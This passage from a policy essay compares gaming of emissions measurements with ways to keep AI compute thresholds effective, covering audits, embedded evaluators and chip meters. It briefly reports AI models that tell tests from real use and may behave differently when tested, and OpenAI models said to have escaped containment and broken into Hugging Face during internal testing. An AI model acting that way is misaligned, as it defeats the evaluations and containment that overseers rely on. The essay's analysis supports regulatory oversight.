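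The official average for new European cars fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to 120 over that period, or 29 per cent. With the ICCT's gaps added, the real average fell from about 185 grams to 170, or 8 per cent, so most of the official reduction appeared only in laboratory tests.

The EU introduced a more realistic laboratory test and a road test for nitrogen oxides in 2017. The new laboratory test narrowed the gap between official and real-world carbon dioxide emissions, but the ICCT found that the gap in Germany grew again, from about 8 per cent in 2018 to 14 per cent in 2022. New cars now record their fuel consumption, and the first data, which the European Commission published in 2024, showed that petrol and diesel cars used about a fifth more fuel than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about three and a half times as much carbon dioxide as they had in the official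 test, because drivers charged them less often than regulators had assumed.

Carmakers also briefly had an incentive to show high emissions under the new test. The EU had set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a starting point measured under that test, so a higher starting figure would make them easier to meet. In 2018 the Commission found signs that manufacturers were declaring higher values than they had measured, and it changed the rules so that the measured values would count.

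### Pollution on unmonitored days

Local governments in the United States could make their air look clean without altering any measurements, because many monitors for airborne particles run only one day in six and the EPA publishes the schedule a year ahead. If the readings put a county over the federal limit, its factories face stricter permits and its government can lose highway funding.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite observations from 2001 to 2013 to compare particle pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around monitors that ran one day in six. Pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The difference was over 7 per cent when a county's recent readings had been close to the limit, and almost nothing when its air had been clean. The gap did not appear around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared where a monitor had been retired. Weather does not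 follow a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of an innocent explanation.

The satellite data did not show who had cut back. Zou found that cities were 10 per cent more likely to issue public warnings, which ask residents and businesses to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running. Large gaps in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days were also more likely in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can therefore reschedule production.

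A site that monitors every sixth day costs about $21,000 a year, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring. With roughly 600 sites on the sparser schedule, the government was saving about $12 million a year. Automatic instruments that run continuously would leave no unmonitored days to exploit, but at the pace Zou observed, the network for the finest particles would not fully switch to them until 2035.

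Continuous instruments help only while they are running, which is why the Acid Rain Program's rules for missing data matter. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found clusters in 14 metropolitan areas that seemed to have been shut down strategically when local officials had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City collected a third fewer samples on such days.

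### Chinese power stations seen from space

China tightened its sulphur dioxide limits in July 2014, when its coal plants already had continuous monitors in their chimneys. The maximum concentration for existing plants fell from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most places and to 50 in key regions, the most polluted and populous areas. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared what 256 plants in four provinces reported with satellite measurements of the air above them.

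Across all the plants, reported concentrations fell by 13.9 per cent after the deadline. The team could check this against satellite data only for 35 plants with few others nearby. Those plants reported a drop of 36.8 per cent, but the satellite data showed a drop of 18.3 per cent, about half as much.

A ratio of one half does not prove false reporting, because the satellite detects sulphur dioxide from every source within 35 kilometres, including factories that the new limits did not cover. Even an honest cut at the power station would look smaller from above. The comparison between regions is stronger evidence. Where the new limit was 200 milligrams, plants reported a fall of 32.5 per cent and the satellite showed 20.8 per cent. In the key regions, plants reported a fall of 51 per cent and the satellite showed almost no fall. Isolated plants accounted for about four-fifths of local generating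 capacity in both groups, so neighbouring power stations do not explain the difference between regions.

Some plants in the key regions reported missing the limit. Reported compliance there fell from 100 per cent to about 50 per cent after the deadline, because many small, old boilers could not meet the new standard. So even if the data were flawed, not all managers had simply entered a passing number. Karplus and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny of the monitors and clear long-term targets.

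### How far the comparison with compute holds

Sulphur dioxide harms people directly when they breathe it or the particles it forms, while a floating-point operation does no direct harm. Chan and colleagues show that even tons of sulphur dioxide are an imperfect measure of harm, because a ton does more damage near a city. But regulators know where each chimney is and can estimate the difference, whereas they have no comparable estimate for compute. OpenAI used at least 30 times as much compute to train GPT-4.5 as DeepSeek used for a model with almost the same score.

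The European laboratory test is therefore a closer parallel to a compute threshold than the Acid Rain Program is. Both use a proxy for what regulators want to control, and the proxy becomes less accurate over time. The ratio of real to official carbon dioxide emissions rose by about 30 per cent in 14 years. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the relationship between FLOP and capability changes by the same proportion in about three months.

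Better technology also has opposite effects under emissions caps and compute caps. If a power station limited to 100 tons halves its emissions per unit of electricity, it can produce the same electricity with 50 tons, or twice as much with 100. The cap limits the harm either way, and cheaper abatement makes it easier for legislators to tighten the cap later. A developer under a fixed compute cap could use a similar efficiency gain to train a more capable model. Data-centre caps meant to protect the grid or the climate work like emissions caps, so a more efficient chip can help as a cleaner boiler does.

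Switching to low-sulphur coal let power stations avoid the cost of cleaning equipment while still cutting sulphur emissions, as Congress wanted. Substitution could defeat a compute threshold, however, because a developer that replaces training compute with inference or distillation may still get the capability that the threshold was meant to catch.

Computing is also much easier to relocate than heavy industry. A company that moves a cement works must build a new one and ship the cement back. A developer can rent chips in another country and download the finished model, and Chinese companies may have rented the equivalent of a million H100s abroad. The weak evidence of leakage from European manufacturing is therefore little reason to expect that AI developers would not move their computing. The northeastern states' experience is more relevant, because buyers on a power grid can switch to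 generators outside the cap almost as easily as developers can switch data centres.

The comparison is more encouraging on measurement. Chips, like chimneys, are physical objects in known buildings, and a data centre could log its chips' operations and electricity use by the hour. However, a chimney monitor measures the pollutant itself, while regulators with a complete log of a chip's operations would still have to decide which ones counted as training. Current AI rules are far from requiring such logs, since developers calculate their own totals. California's fine of at most $1 million per violation is also small compared with the cost of a large training run, whereas an American power company pays more than ten times the usual price of an allowance for each one it fails to buy.

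Outside data from satellites, drivers' fuel records or road tests exposed the problems in all the measurement cases, while the official systems had mostly recorded compliance. Regulators could similarly check a developer's compute report against its electricity bill, but no instrument can measure a model's capabilities from a distance. Capability tests are vulnerable to a new form of Volkswagen's trick. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which may let a model behave differently when tested even if no engineer programmed it to.

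Compliance totals can also mislead. Ellerman and Buchner could not tell from surplus allowances whether companies had cut emissions or been given too many. Similarly, CSIS's count of three models above 10^26 FLOP does not show whether cost, better algorithms or poor outside estimates kept the count low.

Baselines are another shared weakness. Some refrigerant factories raised production in the years that would determine their credits, and carmakers inflated the starting point for their targets. If a government announced that it would limit each AI company to a fraction of its past research compute, companies would have the same reason to use as much compute as possible before the reference date.

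Allowance trading would work badly for AI. Suppose a government issued ten companies allowances for 10^25 FLOP each and let them trade. One company could buy the other nine allowances and train a single model with 10^26 FLOP. Total compute would be unchanged, but the most dangerous model would probably be more capable than any of the ten it replaced. Power companies did something similar on a smaller scale when they moved allowances to the east, where each ton of emissions did more damage.

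A developer also could not make up for a violation afterwards, because the forbidden model would still exist even if the developer's next training run were cancelled. A power company that emits too much sulphur dioxide one year can compensate by emitting less the next, since the gas leaves the air within days.

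## Designs meant to make a single-chokepoint rule last

Environmental regulators often fixed their rules after companies found ways around them, and legislators could do the same with compute thresholds. But each fix usually addresses only one kind of failure. Lowering a threshold makes up for better algorithms but doesn't expose a developer that hides a training run, while an auditor may find the hidden run but can't tell a legislature where to set the threshold.

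### Revising or indexing the number

The simplest remedy for efficiency erosion is to review the threshold on a schedule. California will do this from January 2027, when its Department of Technology must start giving yearly advice on SB 53's definitions. The Carnegie Endowment connects this review to the risk that efficient developers will train dangerous models with less than 10^26 FLOP. It cites DeepSeek's models, which fall below the threshold. US government testers found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar American models.

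The department can only advise, so the threshold stays the same until the legislature passes a new law. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a threshold that legislators correct every year will be 2.8 times as high as it should be just before each correction. If they take a second year to act on the advice, it will be eight times as high as it should be.

A legislature could avoid the delay by writing a formula into the law:

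new threshold = old threshold × (compute needed now ÷ compute needed then).

An automatic formula can lower a compute threshold as developers need less compute to reach the same capability, such as a certain score on a fixed set of tests. If that score took 10^26 FLOP when the law passed and developers can now reach it with 2.5 × 10^25, the threshold falls to 2.5 × 10^25. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the AI Act lets the European Commission change its threshold but has no automatic formula of this kind.

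The compute needed now is hard to measure. Published estimates of the halving time would lower President Biden's threshold of 10^26 to anywhere between 5.2 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25 by December 2026, a nearly 30-fold range. The regulator would also have to decide whose efficiency to measure, since developers can differ as widely as OpenAI and DeepSeek did in early 2025. A formula based on the most efficient developer would cover many weaker models from other developers, while one based on a typical developer would exempt the efficient companies that the regulator most needs to watch. Developers would have another reason to keep their training compute secret, since publishing a low figure could lower the threshold for their own next model.

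An indexed threshold covers more people as it falls. At 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the figure for an eight-month halving time, renting the chips would cost about $2.6 million at the price Heim and Koessler assumed, which some universities could afford. This wider coverage reflects wider access to the capability, but the regulator may not have the staff to supervise everyone covered.

### Following the frontier

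Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of covered models will stay more manageable if the law sets the threshold relative to the largest training run, say at a tenth of it. This threshold rises as training budgets grow, which suits a law meant to find new dangers in the most advanced models. A threshold that falls as training becomes more efficient is better suited to a law about a known danger, such as a model's ability to break into computer systems, because later developers will be able to reproduce that ability with less compute.

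A legislature can also define the frontier by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the best. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail by an average of seven months, so the leading ones would usually qualify, however little compute their developers had used. The regulator would then need a trusted way to compare models, and developers would have a reason to manipulate published benchmark scores.

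Under either definition, a developer starting a training run may not know whether the law will apply, because that depends on its rivals' unpublished models. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by collecting confidential reports and announcing one fixed number a year.

### Designating models below the threshold

The European Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk only if it finds that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those the threshold captures, according to the AI Act's recital, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Officials assess this using criteria in an annex to the Act. The criteria listed in Prighter's *Annex XIII* include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training. The recital also mentions the number of business and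 private users.

Several of these criteria measure the same inputs as the compute threshold, so they give officials little help with a small model that performs unusually well. The number of users is more useful, because a distilled model with 100 million users might deserve attention even if its training compute was modest.

There is no public sign that the Commission has used this power. In February 2026 it gave low priority to rules on the designation criteria, according to an internal document reported in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026). The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and had sent information requests to more than 30 developers by the end of the month, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). In June the Commission appointed the members of a scientific panel that can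 alert it to systemic risks. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, but mentions no designation.

Designation may also do little before a model is released. According to the legal commentary in Huxiu, the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research and prototyping before putting them on the market. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing, so it is unclear whether the Act's duties applied to them. Illinois's law explicitly covers development as well as release.

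### Counting earlier work and related companies

Regulators can make avoidance harder by counting compute from earlier stages, such as generating synthetic data, but they then need to define where the counting stops. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses a covered model to automate much of its research, discovers a better model design, and uses it to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. Regulators would have to decide whether the new model is covered because a covered model helped to invent it, and whether that changes if human researchers did half the work. The example was speculative in 2025, but California's SB 27 and Amodei's proposed waiting period both address models that help to build their successors.

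They describe similar problems with failed training runs that developers restart from an earlier point, and with models that continue to learn while people use them. If all the compute used to run such a model counted as training, any popular model would eventually pass the threshold, and the total would be a poor measure of its capabilities.

Legislators can also count a large modification as a new model. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have done this when a developer used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP to fine-tune a covered model, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. That is 30 per cent of the compute for an original model trained with 10^26 FLOP, close to the one-third the European Commission later adopted, but 3 per cent for one trained with 10^27. A fixed number is easier to apply than a percentage, especially if the original developer has not published its training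 compute, but it treats the same proportional change differently depending on the size of the model.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for how rules should count AI costs and compute. They are meant to leave less room for gaming without discouraging developers from reducing risks. These aims can conflict. Under a cap on research compute, for example, counting safety training could discourage it, while exempting it could leave room for gaming.

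Combining related companies is simpler. SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own (law firm Mayer Brown, 2025), so a large company cannot escape the heavier duties by training its models in a small subsidiary. But the test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up whose revenue jumped from $100 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not count as a large developer until January 2028.

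### "And" and "or"

The number of companies covered by a law with several tests depends on whether a company must meet all of them or only one. The table applies SB 53's thresholds, 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in annual revenue, to five invented companies.

| Company | Largest training run (FLOP) | Annual revenue | Compute and revenue | Compute or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established AI laboratory | 3 × 10^26 | $10 billion | Covered | Covered |
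| Efficient AI laboratory | 6 × 10^25 | $5 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | Not covered | Covered |
| Supermarket chain with a small model | 10^22 | $40 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| University spin-off | 10^24 | $2 million | Not covered | Not covered |

If a law covers only companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, a company can avoid the duties by staying below either one. It would have to stay below both if exceeding one were enough to trigger the duties. California's legislators added the revenue test to the compute test to spare start-ups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But the combined test also exempts a laboratory that earns $5 billion a year and could easily afford to comply, if it trains its models efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold.

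A law that applies to any company above either a compute threshold or a revenue threshold would cover the supermarket chain, which nobody wants to inspect for catastrophic risks. A more careful law might apply to any company with a training run above 10^26 FLOP, and to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and a run above 10^25 FLOP. This would cover both laboratories and the start-up but not the supermarket, though it would also give companies a third threshold to stay below.

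### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would largely replace the compute threshold with a spending test, under which a law would apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passed a certain amount. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. In September 2024, the month Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and programming but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. A spending test would cover OpenAI regardless of how it trained any one model.

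A law aimed at companies can also address risks that do not come from any one model, such as the theft of secret algorithms or an employee's sabotage of safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation should also help the public and government understand dangers before they are obvious. A regulator supervising the whole company should be able to see unreleased models and changes in training methods that a report on one finished model would omit.

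Spending is still a proxy, and companies can adjust it too. In France, many labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined French companies between 1995 and 2007 and found that they clustered just below 50 employees. They estimated that the laws cost companies the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on labour.

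A leading AI company could not easily copy those firms, because cutting its research budget below $100 million would mean leaving the frontier. A company planning to spend $105 million could get below that threshold much more easily. It might also buy research from a contractor or get free computing power from an investor, so the law would have to define spending as carefully as other laws define training compute.

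### Testing capabilities directly

A law could instead impose duties when a model passes a test of a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Better algorithms would not weaken this rule, because a capable model would pass however little compute its developer used. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use test results this way in their safety policies.

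Such a law needs another rule to decide who must take the tests. Legislators would probably base that rule on compute or spending, to spare small companies the expense, and it would again miss some models. The tests would also come too late if the law is meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing.

Developers have a lot of control over evaluation results because they decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, as Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. She proposes a public classification of these decisions, so that the European AI Office could compare companies without requiring them all to make the same choices. A company that stopped testing early would then at least have to disclose it.

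Models can also increasingly tell when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank IAPS, describes this as a challenge to these safety policies.

### Audits, embedded evaluators and whistleblowers

None of these designs stops a developer from submitting false figures. SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management and gives the state some means of checking it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report meant to help California carry out this approach, concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

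Brundage and colleagues propose audits of the whole company, in which outsiders could examine how it allocates compute, interview staff and look at models it uses only internally. They divide audits into four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current audits, and the second, which relies less on the company's own statements, is a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. An audit may therefore expose careless accounting, but it cannot yet rule out a hidden training run.

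Audits also go out of date. If a company produces a new model every six and a half weeks, as Anthropic may have done in autumn 2026, it will produce eight between the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to expire automatically when the conditions they relied on change.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to its employees', so they could see changes as they happen. The heads of several leading AI companies called for them in September 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments would start with how a company monitors its own AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned with human intentions.

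On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had pledged on 12 September. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

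The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which rules out payment that depends on the findings, ownership by an AI company, and other significant business with one. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the Forum's separate, more detailed standard because its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Even an evaluator paid a fixed fee may be influenced by the hope that the company will invite it back.

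People move between these organisations. Contributors to *Trust but Verify*, for example, have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services. Banning such moves would shrink an already small pool of experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods in both directions and standard contracts that prevent companies from seeking out lenient auditors. Under AB 1, the state would assign the evaluators instead of letting companies choose, but officials would have to find enough good ones. Hungary has proposed that the EU place its own safety teams inside the laboratories, Martino Lena reports. The AI Office will discuss access, publication rights and qualifications at a workshop in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*.

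Employees may notice a breach that outsiders miss. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks and requires anonymous reporting channels, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A large hidden training run needs engineers, chips and power, so several people would probably know about it. Protecting whistleblowers costs little, but it depends on at least one of those people being willing to risk a well-paid career. Payments to informants, which CNAS proposed for chip smuggling, would offset some of that risk.

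### Meters on chips

A meter built into each chip would count operations and could stop the chip at a set limit. It would be the closest equivalent to the continuous monitors in American power-station chimneys. Samar Ansari, an engineer at the University of Chester, compared such a meter with other tools in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Tool | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | Usable now |
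| Physical inspection of data centres | Usable now |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Usable now if the data centre cooperates |
| Meter or off switch built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| Training that starts only when several parties approve it cryptographically | Speculative |

Ansari's third category, "requires R&D", covers ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip meters, and another four years to get enough of them in use. If work had started in December 2026, meters would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The location checks proposed for exported chips could arrive sooner, because some versions need only software.

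There are three main designs. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, using less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors. Another puts a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything the chip does, though nobody knows how much this would slow the chip down. The cheapest would use the performance counters that H100s already contain. Engineers designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest protection against a determined cheat. He suggests using the counters for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and sealed processors for international agreements.

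For treaties, he argues that meters need only reveal tampering, not make it impossible. Nuclear inspectors work in a similar way. That standard is easier to meet, but it helps only if inspectors can visit the chips and governments act on what they find.

Even with a perfect meter, the regulator would have to decide which operations count as training and how to add up the work of thousands of chips. The limits would also need to be adjustable. If the compute needed for a given capability kept halving every eight months, it would fall about 300-fold in the five and a half years before the first meters were widespread.

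### The price of a better rule

With a fixed compute threshold, a developer can work out before training whether the law will apply. Most designs meant to make the rule last remove some of that certainty, because the answer then depends on rivals' models, the history of the training data or an official's assessment. This hurts small companies more than large ones, which already employ lawyers to follow such questions.

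Discretion also creates something new to lobby over, because officials who can tighten a rule can often loosen it or leave it alone. The European Commission has had the power to designate models for more than a year without any sign of using it, and it has proposed lowering its own carbon cap more slowly. A formula is harder to ignore, but one based on a bad measurement will keep moving the threshold in the wrong direction until legislators intervene.

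The more expensive checks are easier to justify when a law covers few companies. Suppose a team of embedded evaluators costs $5 million a year. Placing a team in each of ten leading companies would cost $50 million a year, a small sum next to their budgets. Covering 150 developers would cost $750 million, and there would be far too few qualified evaluators. A legislature could reserve the teams for the largest companies and ask the others only for a compute estimate and a short report. A dangerous model from a smaller company might then go unexamined until someone reported it or the regulator designated it.

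This division of work is possible under a reporting threshold because officials can correct a mistake later by asking for more tests. Under a ceiling or licence, they would have to settle arguments about counting and designation before training began. Developers of harmless models would have to wait for a decision, and the developer of a dangerous model could use the same arguments to delay a refusal.
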